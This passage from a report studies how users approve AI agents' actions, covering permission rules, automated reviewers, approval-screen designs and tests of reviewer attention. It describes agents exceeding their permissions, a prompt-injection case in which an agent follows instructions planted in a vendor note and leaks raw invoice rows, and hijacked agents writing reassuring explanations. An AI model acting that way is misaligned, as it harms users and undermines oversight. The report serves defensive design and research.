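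A broad permission can also cause trouble on the first day. A software practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about giving an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed. In their survey, 22.4% of respondents said they refused blanket permission and preferred to answer each time. Many of the people who chose "ask" in Yan's study may have felt the same way.

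An expiry date would help, but ConLeash can't yet express a rule such as "allow for today". Users could also withdraw a permission later, but only six of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let them change or revoke permissions, and two of those six allowed it only between sessions. Two other proposals learned rules from users' decisions but gave users no way to undo what the software had learned. Michael and Roesner also found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw access to a folder permanently. A new session started without access, but an old session still had it when they reopened it.

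Permissions can also overlap. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system in which a user can create two permissions that cover the same month of a calendar. Deleting one doesn't necessarily end the agent's access, because the other may still allow it, and the user has to keep track of the overlap.

Standing refusals are safer than standing approvals when circumstances change. If a refusal goes out of date, it blocks something useful and the user soon notices. With an outdated approval, the user may not notice until the agent has done something harmful, such as sending a salary list to a customer.

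### Leaving it to an automated reviewer

Software doesn't get bored with approval requests. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers. Yan's study didn't test this advantage, because its reviewer could only allow an action or pass it to the participant. The reviewer identified every case of overreach, but participants then approved 46% of them.

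If the reviewer had instead blocked every action it wasn't willing to allow, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions, including the 6 a.m. ride to the airport. A reviewer can see that a payment deserves attention without knowing whether the user wants to make it.

An AI system might learn more about a user's wishes from their past decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant should be able to share in various situations, then built a model to predict their answers. With no history of a person's choices, the model was right 66.9% of the time. A record of one to four earlier queries improved its accuracy by 10.8%, and the full system reached 85.1%. It still got roughly one decision in seven wrong, which is too many for medical or financial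 records. Its most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate, so it could help choose which requests a person needs to see.

Where an organisation already knows its limits, a fixed rule is safer than a model's judgement. *Janus* (2026) describes tests in which an AI model approved loans. The model stayed within the lending limit when its instructions included it. Without that instruction, the model approved six loans over the limit in the corrected version of the test, and a fixed check blocked all six. In further tests, the researchers replaced the model with a stand-in that approved everything. The fixed check blocked all 41 requests that declared an amount over the limit, but it paid seven that understated the amount because, like a prover, it could only work with the facts it received.

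### Experts and smart readers

Experts could do some of the checking before any user sees a request. ClauZ3 already relies on an engineer to define terms such as `only`, and an independent body could certify those definitions and the sentences that summarise them. It could also reject terms that most people misunderstand. Experts make mistakes, as earlier sections showed, but they can publish their work and correct it. They still can't tell whether `bob@example.com` is the Bob the user meant.

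*Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (Arbel and Becher, 2022) describes "smart readers", AI tools that read contracts for consumers who don't read them. They can simplify a contract, adapt the explanation to the person, interpret particular terms, and rank the contract against others. An agent's user could have a smart reader read each agent contract and raise only the surprising parts.

Arbel (2024), in *How Smart Are Smart Readers?*, had several language models simplify the terms of well-known companies. The models cut the contracts to about 30% of their length on average, and in one comparison reading time fell from almost 21 minutes to about six. (An abstract of the same study, quoted in Public Citizen's *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses*, gives a smaller reduction of 49%.) The simplified versions usually kept the main point but sometimes changed people's rights. Netflix's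 terms made payments non-refundable to the extent the law permitted, but in the simplified version Netflix couldn't give refunds. A simplified arbitration clause from the *Wall Street Journal* omitted the customer's right to complain to government agencies.

Those models are now several generations old, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes. Better models won't remove every problem, though. Arbel and Becher warn that companies could word their contracts to mislead the software. And if millions of people use the same software, they will all get the same wrong answer when it makes a mistake, whereas people reading for themselves make different mistakes.

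If people leave the check to software, it matters who supplies that software. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, imagine AI agents that automatically reject privacy terms after a consumer has explained in ordinary language what to avoid. They worry that companies that profit from personal data would offer lenient versions of these agents, and that app stores would rank them above stricter ones. A company that sells an email agent would have a similar conflict of interest if it also supplied the software that approves the agent's plans, because every refusal makes its product look less useful.

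Agent contracts should at least be easier to read than Netflix's terms, because the reader could use a prover to compare a guarantee with limits the user set, and clever wording wouldn't help the agent. But the user would have to set those limits first, and the people in Yan's study mostly preferred not to.

### Protection that doesn't depend on consent

The law can set minimum terms that people can't waive with a click, which would protect those who read nothing and have no software to read for them. Pasquale and Carter suggest that people perhaps shouldn't be able to sign away certain kinds of control over their data. Their example is a banking app that offers customers a small discount for letting it track what they do in every other app. Each customer might sensibly accept, but once enough of them do, the bank knows a great deal about its customers' lives and can earn far more than the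 discounts cost it. Customers who understood the offer better wouldn't solve this problem, because it comes from everyone's choices together.

An equivalent rule for agents might require the provider to refund any payment that went beyond the user's request, even if the user had clicked "approve". That would go further than blanket assent and would give the provider a reason to stop such payments before the user was asked to approve them.

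If the aim is only to prevent harm, there is a stronger case for these alternatives than for asking people to approve each action. Most people don't read the requests, and many who do will misunderstand something. A minimum term or a certified definition protects both careless and careful users, and it works equally well however many requests they receive.

But asking has purposes besides preventing harm. Michael and Roesner imagine a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would frustrate someone who books through a small specialist travel agency, and it would be too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share their passport details. No expert or regulator can choose correctly for both people. Similarly, only the user can say whether Ann should receive the release report.

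Whoever takes over the checking must also answer for mistakes. According to Arbel and Becher, people have limited recourse against the makers or sellers of a smart reader that gets a contract wrong. They also warn lawmakers against expanding the "duty to read" too early on the grounds that software can now do the reading. A premature expansion could take away consumers' existing protection because they have a tool that is supposed to replace it. An agent's provider might similarly argue that a user with an automated reviewer has no excuse for missing a bad plan.

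Good records would make it easier to settle such disputes. *Janus* stores a signed record before each action takes effect and ties every approval to the exact proposal, so an outsider can later check who approved what. Such a record can stop a provider from passing off a model's decision as the user's, though it can't show that the decision was good. When Claude created that email draft under "Needs approval", the only sign that it hadn't asked the user was a line in the browser's log, where hardly anyone would look.

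## What should an approval screen show?

Standing rules and automated reviewers reduce the number of requests that reach the user, but the user has to decide the remaining ones from what is on the screen. ClauZ3's working version shows the formal guarantee with the code collapsed beneath it. Its developers have also drafted a fuller screen, but they have built only part of it and don't report testing it on users.

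### ClauZ3's draft screen

In the draft's example, an agent proposes to email Bob that a report is ready. The screen starts with a list of labeled claims.

| Label | Claim |
|---|---|
| Proven | Every email recipient is in `["bob@example.com"]` |
| Proven | The program writes no files |
| Not proven | Nobody gets more than one email |
| Unknown | What the email says |

The program's calls to the trusted layer appear below these, followed by the agent's own explanation. The user can approve once, approve and remember the decision, reject, or ask for changes, and can always type a question or comment in a box.

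The labels address the assumptions readers make about what a summary leaves out. Listing the email's contents as unknown shows that the proof does not cover them.

"Not proven" is less helpful, because it could mean that the claim is false, that the prover couldn't settle it, or that nobody asked the prover to check it. The draft's example lists a single call to `send_email`. If that call runs only once, the prover could easily confirm that Bob won't get two emails, so the label would worry the user for no reason. The screen would be clearer if it said "false" and showed the counterexample when there is one, and said "not checked" otherwise.

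The draft keeps the agent's explanation apart from the verified facts because a hijacked agent can write a reassuring explanation for a harmful plan.

The comment box helps users who would accept a slightly different plan. With only "yes" and "no" to choose from, they might approve a nearly right guarantee to avoid losing the agent's work. In the draft, a user can type "prove that no one is emailed twice", and the agent has to submit a new request. If the user asks who will get the email, the approval service answers from the proof record. If the record doesn't contain the answer, the service tells the user and asks the agent for a stronger guarantee. There seems to be demand for a comment box. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), four of twelve people using a web-browsing agent wanted to suggest an alternative when it asked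 for approval.

The approve-and-remember button is riskier because one click could create a standing rule that covers many later plans. The developers list how to do this safely as an open question.

### Stating the consequence

The draft screen doesn't show the user's original request, so the user has to remember it. The Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL), the screen proposed in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, shows the request at the top.

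In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the email tool and approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request looks wrong unless the user knows how the agent made the file. A proof that the email goes only to the auditor would also succeed.

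CCL follows four principles:

- **Restate the user's intent.** The screen quotes "summary totals only" exactly as the user wrote it.
- **Show the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from a trusted record of what the agent did, and the software checks again if any of them changes after the user has reviewed the request.
- **Combine the action with its history.** A statement just above the buttons explains that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that approval would send it to the auditor. The user decides whether that breaks the restriction.
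- **Let the user check every claim.** The statement links to the recorded events behind it, and any gaps in the evidence appear as gaps.

Eighty unpaid volunteers tested four screens, 20 per screen. Each person made 12 decisions (960 in total), and half of the requests broke the user's restriction. The conventional screen briefly described the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's restriction and a full log of events in time order. The fourth, CCL, contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence.

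| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| CCL | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Only the difference between the last two rows shows the effect of organising it. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 points lower with CCL than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 90% chance that organising the information better helped at all. That is encouraging, but the benefit could be very small.

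People took about twice as long with CCL as with the conventional screen, found it more work, and turned down slightly more harmless requests. But their approval would give a company stronger evidence that a request is safe. By the formula given earlier, approval on the conventional screen multiplies the odds that a request is dangerous by 0.60 (55.0 ÷ 91.7), and approval on CCL multiplies them by 0.28. Those figures come from volunteers for whom half the requests were unsafe. Someone who sees one unsafe request a month would have much more opportunity to stop reading the screens.

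Some unsafe requests depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 out of 30 of these with CCL and 7 out of 30 with the log. The paper suggests that a single statement may compress too much, and that a small diagram or step-by-step explanation might work better for such cases.

The statement also has to be correct. The study's participants saw correct statements, but in real use, software would have to trace the file's history to produce them. In a separate test with 120 violations, the software raised an alert for 107, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge six. Without the comparison with the user's own restriction, it caught only 30 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. Knowing what the user originally asked for evidently helps software catch violations, as it helps people.

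The same software can block actions without asking anyone. With one small model, blocking everything it flagged or couldn't judge cut the attack runs that did harm from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed ordinary tasks fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. But when some of the records were missing, the agent completed only 76.7% of ordinary tasks. The paper therefore suggests letting the software block clear violations and sending uncertain cases to a person with an explanation of what evidence is missing.

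ClauZ3 could adopt the first two principles fairly easily, but it couldn't yet produce CCL's statement about the invoice rows because it doesn't track where an email's text came from.

### Examples of what a guarantee allows

CCL describes what one action would do, but a guarantee usually allows much more than the plan the user sees. People who read a specification tend to think of only one good outcome, so a screen could help by showing a bad outcome that the guarantee also allows.

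A solver can find such an example. Let G be the guarantee and C a condition that users often want, such as "nobody gets more than one email". The solver looks for a run r that satisfies G and breaks C:

r ∈ Allowed(G) and r ∉ Allowed(C)

For "every email goes to Bob", the software could return an example in which Bob gets two emails. The trusted layer's engineer would have to write the list of conditions, since a solver has no information about what users dislike. If the condition involves a quantity, the software could look for the worst case, which for a payment capped at $500 is a payment of $500. The number of emails to Bob has no worst case, so the screen should show that it is unlimited.

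The example should also show whether the current program could do the bad thing. ClauZ3's receipt covers one program. If that program can send only one email, a warning about forty would be misleading, and the prover could add the missing limit to the agent contract. But if the user wants to save the guarantee as a standing rule, a later program might send forty.

Nobody seems to have tested worst-case examples like these on people approving an agent's plan. In the capture-the-flag study described earlier, people who drew their own examples did no better than people who only read the rules. But their drawings mostly showed winning paths, and a solver would have shown them a losing one. Sample reports confused readers in the differential privacy experiment, so one well-chosen example is probably safer than several.

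In a related technique, the user chooses between two guarantees by judging a case that one allows and the other forbids. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* describes a robot that should deliver each object before picking up another. At one point the software has two candidate rules. The first requires only that a delivery follow every pickup, while the second also forbids another pickup in between. The software asks whether "pick up, pick up, deliver" is acceptable, and the user says no, which eliminates the first rule. If two rules allow exactly the same cases, they mean the same thing and the software doesn't need to ask.

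In that example the software needed answers about 16 cases to find the right rule, which is far too many for an approval screen. Bob's email would need fewer answers, because ClauZ3's vocabulary is small. One question, such as "Would it be all right if Bob got this twice?", would distinguish "only Bob" from "only Bob, at most once". But the paper tested its method with a simulated user who always knew the right answer, and real people sometimes don't.

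### Approving tests

People have tried a similar technique for checking AI-written code. Lahiri's figures for TiCoder, cited earlier, come from Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*. (Lahiri calls the 15 participants professional developers, but about half were academics.) TiCoder writes several candidate programs and tests for them, then asks the user whether a test's answer is right. It prefers a test that splits the candidates evenly, because either reply then removes about half of them. Each test's score is

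smaller group ÷ larger group

If three of six programs pass a test and three fail, the score is 1. If five pass and one fails, it is 0.2.

In the study, each programmer did three tasks, each with five programs, one of them correct. For one task, they saw all five programs at once. For another, they first approved or rejected two tests, and the software discarded the programs that didn't match their answers. For the third, they had to supply the tests' answers themselves. Approving or rejecting tests produced the rise from 40% to 84% reported earlier. When people supplied the answers, they judged the programs correctly 64% of the time, which wasn't reliably better than having no tests. People also reported less mental effort when they approved or rejected tests. Part of the gain may have come from having fewer programs left to examine.

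One of the tests asked for the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the software suggest the correct answer, 0, agreed with it. Half of those who had to work it out themselves said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the software had suggested it. In another task, though, both suggested answers were wrong and everyone rejected them. A mistake at this stage removes the correct program, so people need a way to skip a question.

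These results support asking users about specific cases, at least if the users are programmers. The technique may suit approval screens even better, because an email user could say whether Bob should get two copies without reading any code, but this hasn't been tested.

### A formal language that reads like English

Another approach is to make the formal guarantee readable enough that nobody has to summarise it. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, do this for Ansible, a language for managing remote computers. Suppose a user asks to copy a file from one place to another. That could mean copying it within the remote machine, from the user's machine to the remote one, or in the opposite direction. Councilman and colleagues meant the first, but all six language models they tried copied the file from the user's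 machine. In their formal query language, the request has to spell this out, as in:

`copy files with glob="*.war" from remote /tmp to controller /backup`

The user confirms the same line that the verifier checks programs against, so there is no separate summary that could be wrong. The language also hides technical details. For example, a user can write "numpy", a popular Python package, and the system looks up what each operating system calls it.

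Their system can also list what a program assumes or adds. If the user asks for a copy of a code repository, one program may assume that git, the necessary tool, is already installed, and another may install it. Either could be fine, but only the user knows which. A similar list for Bob's email might include "Assumes that bob@example.com is the Bob you meant", which no proof can confirm.

Councilman and colleagues evaluated the verifier on 21 tasks. It verified correct programs in 83% of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92%, but these results don't show whether users understand the language. The capture-the-flag players did no better with literal English than with symbols. In a survey of the field, Lahiri describes ways of explaining formal properties to people as "largely unexplored".

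### A screen for Bob's email

An approval screen that combined several of these ideas might look like this:

```text
YOU ASKED
  "Email Bob a status update about today's release."

IF YOU APPROVE
  The program will try to send one email:
    To:      bob@example.com
    Message: "The release is out"
  You can't take it back once it is sent.

PROVED
  Every email recipient is in ["bob@example.com"].

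NOT LIMITED BY THIS GUARANTEE
  How many emails Bob gets, or what they say.
  For example, it would allow 40 emails to Bob.
  This program sends only one.  [Add that limit]

[Send]   [Don't send]   [Ask or change something]
```

The first line, the user's request, has to come from the software that received it, because a hijacked agent might misquote it. The next part comes from the prover's records of the program's emails, and the sentence under "Proved" comes from a fixed template. None of these parts needs a language model, so showing the request can't lead a model to make the summary match it.

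The mock-up is this simple because the program contains the whole message. If the text came from a file that might change, the screen would have to name the file and mark its contents as unknown. A screen for ten emails would be much longer. Nobody has tested this mock-up, and a user who sees it forty times a day may stop reading after the first line.

### Getting people to look

Designers can make people engage with the important text before they approve. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested several ways of doing this. Some designs made people retype the text or drag the mouse across it, and others revealed it gradually or delayed the approval button.

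In one experiment, people who thought they were reviewing online games saw what looked like a request from Windows to install software. The publisher was either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft". With an ordinary dialog, 61% of people installed the software from the fake publisher, compared with 32% of those who had to retype the publisher's name. Retyping made little difference when the publisher really was Microsoft (63% against 60%), so it seems to have helped people tell the two apart.

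But 31 people retyped the fake name and installed the software anyway. Afterwards, 23 of them could identify the name, so they had evidently read it. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the odd name often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. A user might similarly notice `mallory@example.com` and approve the email because the screen says "proved".

The second experiment was less encouraging. Retyping reduced approvals from 51% to 7% when a game asked for access to every file on the computer, but it also reduced them from 57% to 23% when the game asked only to store a website cookie. Few people saw the retyping version, but many of those who did seem to have refused because approving was a nuisance.

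The 14% figure mentioned earlier comes from the third experiment, which had 872 participants. The line that changed told people that they could press "No" and finish early. Only 15% did so straight away when the line was shown in yellow on black, compared with 58% when they had to drag the mouse across it and 73% when they had to retype it. Dragging took a median of 37 seconds the first time and under five seconds once people had learned how.

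In *Harder to Ignore?*, a 2014 follow-up, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues varied how often people saw the dialog before it changed. With the ordinary version, repetition cut to a third the share of people who responded to the change, but it made no difference with two designs that made people interact with the text itself.

The dialogs in these two studies of habituation had nothing to do with security, and people who ignored them lost only a little time. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) added a penalty. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct click and lost everything they had earned if they clicked through a dialog they should have heeded. Among 1,236 people, this threat significantly reduced mistakes. Those who had just lost their bonus were slightly more careful for a while. Users with something to lose may therefore pay more attention than participants in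 a typical experiment.

An approval screen should save such obstacles for unusual requests. It could leave the "Send" button inactive until the user has clicked on every address they haven't approved before. The email to Bob would then need no extra step most days, but if a request added `mallory@example.com`, the user would have to click on that address before sending.

Varying a screen's appearance also helps, as the app-store experiment showed. In earlier work that Busse and colleagues describe, Brustoloni and a colleague adapted email warnings to their context and told users that other people could read their answers. The warnings resisted habituation in the laboratory, but Busse and colleagues think they would take too much work to use widely. If an agent's approval screen looks different every time, users will also find it harder to recognise a fake one.

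When a saved rule lets a plan through without asking the user, ClauZ3's draft records which rule applied and can send a quiet notification. Showing fewer requests should leave people more attention for each, but they don't necessarily use it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the two groups that saw fewer requests approved a larger share of the overreach they were asked about.

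### Clearer screens and false confidence

A well-organised screen can also make people overconfident. After watching people use the web-browsing agent, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display for checking its answers. It listed the requirements for a correct answer, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. It also listed the agent's assumptions and linked everything to the relevant screenshots.

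Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged eight answers each, four with the new display and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong. People took an average of 230 seconds to spot a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. Accuracy barely changed, as they judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one. But when they mistook a wrong answer for a right one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. Their confidence was no higher with the new display when they accepted a right answer.

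All of these differences are uncertain because so few people took part. The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. The display showed a tick whenever the agent reported meeting a requirement, even when it was mistaken. A tick on ClauZ3's screen would be far more reliable, because it would mean that the prover had established the claim. But a user could still read three ticks as approval of the whole plan, including the parts that nobody checked. It would be safer to put the word "proved" only beside the exact claim it applies to, and never at the top of the screen.

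The agent's reasoning can have a similar effect. In an earlier round of the same research, people who wrongly accepted an answer often explained that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions, though the tasks differed. This is another reason to put the agent's explanation last, or to hide it until the user asks for it.

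Even people who check carefully can check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents whose work contained hidden faults. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the fault. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding faults varied widely. For Bob's email, a user could study the proof for an hour without learning whether the message is fit to send. The screen should therefore display the message prominently, with a clear notice that nobody has checked it.

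## How can an approval screen be tested?

The mock-up for Bob's email looks reasonable, but so did the display with the green ticks, which seems to have made people more confident in their mistakes. A company that wants to test its screen will probably start with data it already has, such as an approval log and perhaps a satisfaction survey, but neither can show whether users understood what they approved.

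### What approvals and ratings leave out

A high approval rate, such as Claude Code's 97%, doesn't show whether users read anything. A low rate might mean that users are careful or that the screen confuses them.

Ratings can also miss differences in how much overreach people let through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the group with standing rules let through the most overreach, but none of its five ratings, which covered topics such as control and understanding, differed reliably from the other groups'.

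Confidence is no better a measure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers handed in code with an unfixed hidden fault 43 times, and in 34 of those cases rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through, the researchers showed each programmer how their first three solutions had done. Average confidence on tasks with a hidden fault then fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably separated the faults that people fixed from those they missed. Time spent did, averaging 10.8 minutes for the fixed faults and 5.8 for the missed ones. But confused readers are also slow, and people who used the Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL) decided faster than people with the full log while approving fewer unsafe requests.

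### Asking what the guarantee allows

A more direct test is to ask people what the guarantee allows. ClauZ3's developers want users to be able to tell, from the guarantee alone, whether a program will email anyone but Bob. That is a fair question, but anyone can answer it by repeating the guarantee. "Could this plan email Bob twice?" is harder, because the reader has to notice that `emails.only(['bob@example.com'])` doesn't limit the number of emails.

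The question needs careful wording, because a plan may do less than its guarantee permits. To test whether someone understands the guarantee, a tester should hide the program and explain that the plan might do anything the guarantee permits. The right answer is then "yes" if there is a permitted run in which the event happens, and a solver can look for one in the same way that it finds a worst case.

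| Could this happen? | Only Bob | Only Bob, at most one email |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gets an email | No | No |
| Bob gets two emails | Yes | No |
| Bob gets no email | Yes | Yes |
| Bob gets a ten-page email | Yes | Yes |

Someone who assumes that a proved plan can't do anything odd would answer "no" every time and get three of these eight questions right. A fair set would have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, so that someone who gave the same answer every time would get only half the questions right.

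Some of ClauZ3's terms could supply harder questions. For example, its email guarantee `same_content` takes two addresses and means only that they have at least one message in common, although its name suggests that they get all the same emails. If the addresses were Bob's and Ann's, users could be asked, "Could Ann get an email that Bob doesn't?" Anyone who relied on the name would wrongly answer no.

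Questions also teach people what to look for. A person who has just considered whether Bob could get two emails will look for a limit on the next screen. Testers should therefore ask their questions after the person has decided, and only about a few of the requests.

They can also ask how sure people are and compare the answers with how often people are right. The Brier score does this. If fᵢ is someone's stated confidence in their i-th answer, from 0 to 1, and oᵢ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score over N answers is

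Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower score is better. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the score was 0.210 for the conventional prompt, 0.164 for the full log and 0.143 for CCL. Most of that improvement probably came from people being right more often, and little from knowing when they were wrong. People made the right decision 80.8% of the time with CCL. If they had all stated 80.8% confidence every time, they would have scored 0.155 (0.808 × 0.192), nearly as good as the actual 0.143.

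### Telling requests apart or just refusing more

A screen can reduce unsafe approvals without helping anyone recognise an unsafe request. For example, a red banner reading "Danger" above every request might make people refuse more requests of every kind. The CCL study therefore also counted approvals of harmless requests.

Signal detection theory turns those two rates into two more useful numbers, discrimination and readiness to approve. It assumes that every request gives the reader some impression of danger, that unsafe requests give a stronger impression on average, and that the reader refuses when the impression passes a threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of safe and unsafe requests, in standard deviations. Readiness to approve is the height of the threshold.

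Let H be the share of harmless requests that people approve and U the share of unsafe ones. Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(U)

readiness to approve = ½ × [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(U)]

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives equivalent formulas for tests of how well people check AI-assisted work. d′ is 0 when people approve both kinds of request equally often. Readiness is 0 when people wrongly approve and wrongly refuse at the same rate, and positive when they lean towards approval.

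For the conventional prompt, H is 91.7% and U is 55.0%, so d′ is 1.383 − 0.126, or about 1.26. The table below shows d′ for each screen in the CCL study, calculated the same way from the pooled decisions of its 20 users.

| Screen | Harmless approved | Unsafe approved | d′ | Readiness to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 90.0% | 43.3% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
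| Full log | 87.5% | 32.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| CCL | 85.8% | 24.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People with the fuller screens were better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, and also more reluctant to approve anything. If the conventional prompt's users had approved as few harmless requests as CCL's users did, but had been no better at telling requests apart (d′ still 1.26), they would have approved 42.7% of unsafe requests. By that calculation, reluctance accounts for about 12 of the 31 points between the two groups' approval rates for unsafe requests, and better discrimination for about 19. To reach CCL's 24.2% through reluctance alone, the conventional prompt's users would have had to refuse 29% of harmless requests.

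The gap in d′ between the log and CCL is only 0.17. Even if every decision were independent, its 95% interval would run from about −0.35 to 0.69. Decisions by the same person tend to be alike, so the true uncertainty is greater. Pooling also hides differences between people. If some approve nearly everything and others refuse nearly everything, the pooled d′ will be lower than a typical person's.

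Calculating d′ for each person would be better, but six unsafe requests are hardly enough. Someone who refuses all six has an unsafe approval rate of zero, which makes d′ infinite. A standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of requests, so zero out of six becomes 0.5 out of 7, or about 7%.

The same distinction applies to automated reviewers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines how AI overseers respond to a longer and more rigorous-looking account of how another system reached its answer. They might become worse at spotting errors, or they might reject more answers, whether right or wrong. Either change can affect an accuracy score, so the score alone doesn't show which one occurred.

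The theory also gives a best threshold. A reader who wants to keep total costs down should refuse when the impression is at least β times as likely to come from an unsafe request as from a harmless one, where

β = (number of harmless requests ÷ number of unsafe requests) × (cost of a wrong refusal ÷ cost of a wrong approval)

If one request in a thousand is unsafe, and approving it is 50 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, then β is about 20. A reader with CCL's d′ who followed this rule perfectly would approve 99.5% of harmless requests and 79% of unsafe ones. So a high unsafe approval rate can come from someone who is behaving sensibly. That person needs a screen that makes unsafe requests easier to recognise, because telling them to be more careful would only slow them down.

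### Rare targets and planted tests

Ordinary users will meet unsafe requests far less often than people in the CCL study did, and people miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare. When Wolfe and colleagues made a target appear 1% of the time instead of 50%, the share that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a game with 78 kinds of illegal item spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

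Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets more often. People may stop searching sooner or answer "nothing there" too quickly, while *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes much of the effect to people thinking about something else. These experiments used visual searches, and reading a one-line guarantee may be different. Still, an extra address in a list is a small thing to find, and someone using the approval screen has as little reason to expect it as the participants had to expect a target.

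Airports respond to this problem by planting fake threats. Threat image projection, which many countries require, adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and notifies screeners when they have caught one. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that under EU rules, screeners at many airports who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

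An approval service could similarly show an occasional request with an unwanted recipient and no program behind it. Anthropic's vendor did something close to this by planting a dangerous command in each tester's session. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as code changes with a hidden back door, in the work of AI companies' own agents and measuring the share that neither automated monitors nor human reviewers catch. According to the paper, nobody has yet published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors pass on.

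Planted tests have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate a sample of 600 planted images, and 34% contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws can score well without getting better at finding guns. On an approval screen, `mallory@example.com` would also look planted. A colleague's address with one letter changed would be a better test, as would a guarantee that no longer limits the number of emails.

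Planted tests also change the behaviour they measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with known targets, followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the real targets without more false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the added displays worked by making targets seem more common, and that they mainly helped with targets of the same kind. An approval service that planted only strange addresses might therefore train its users to check addresses and overlook missing limits. If a company stopped planting tests after measuring its users' catch rate, that rate would probably overstate how much they caught afterwards.

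Other results are less favourable and suggest that planted tests are better for measuring attention than for improving it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

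### Weeks, stakes and deception

Sessions lasted about 20 minutes in the CCL study and about 11 minutes in the study of standing rules, so neither study can show what happens after a month. In the app-store experiment described earlier, students who always saw the same design got much worse at rejecting risky apps within three weeks. A screen that does well on its first day may therefore do worse after weeks of use.

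Seeing a failure may make people more careful only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the faulty task came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with no fault came in between. These figures come from 18 people, so they are only suggestive.

Participants also need something to lose, but researchers can't risk their real money or private messages, so they usually offer payments instead. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, though a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward when the two conflicted. Siu and colleagues paid for correct answers but suggest studying losses instead, because mistakes with real systems are more likely to bring punishment than a missed bonus.

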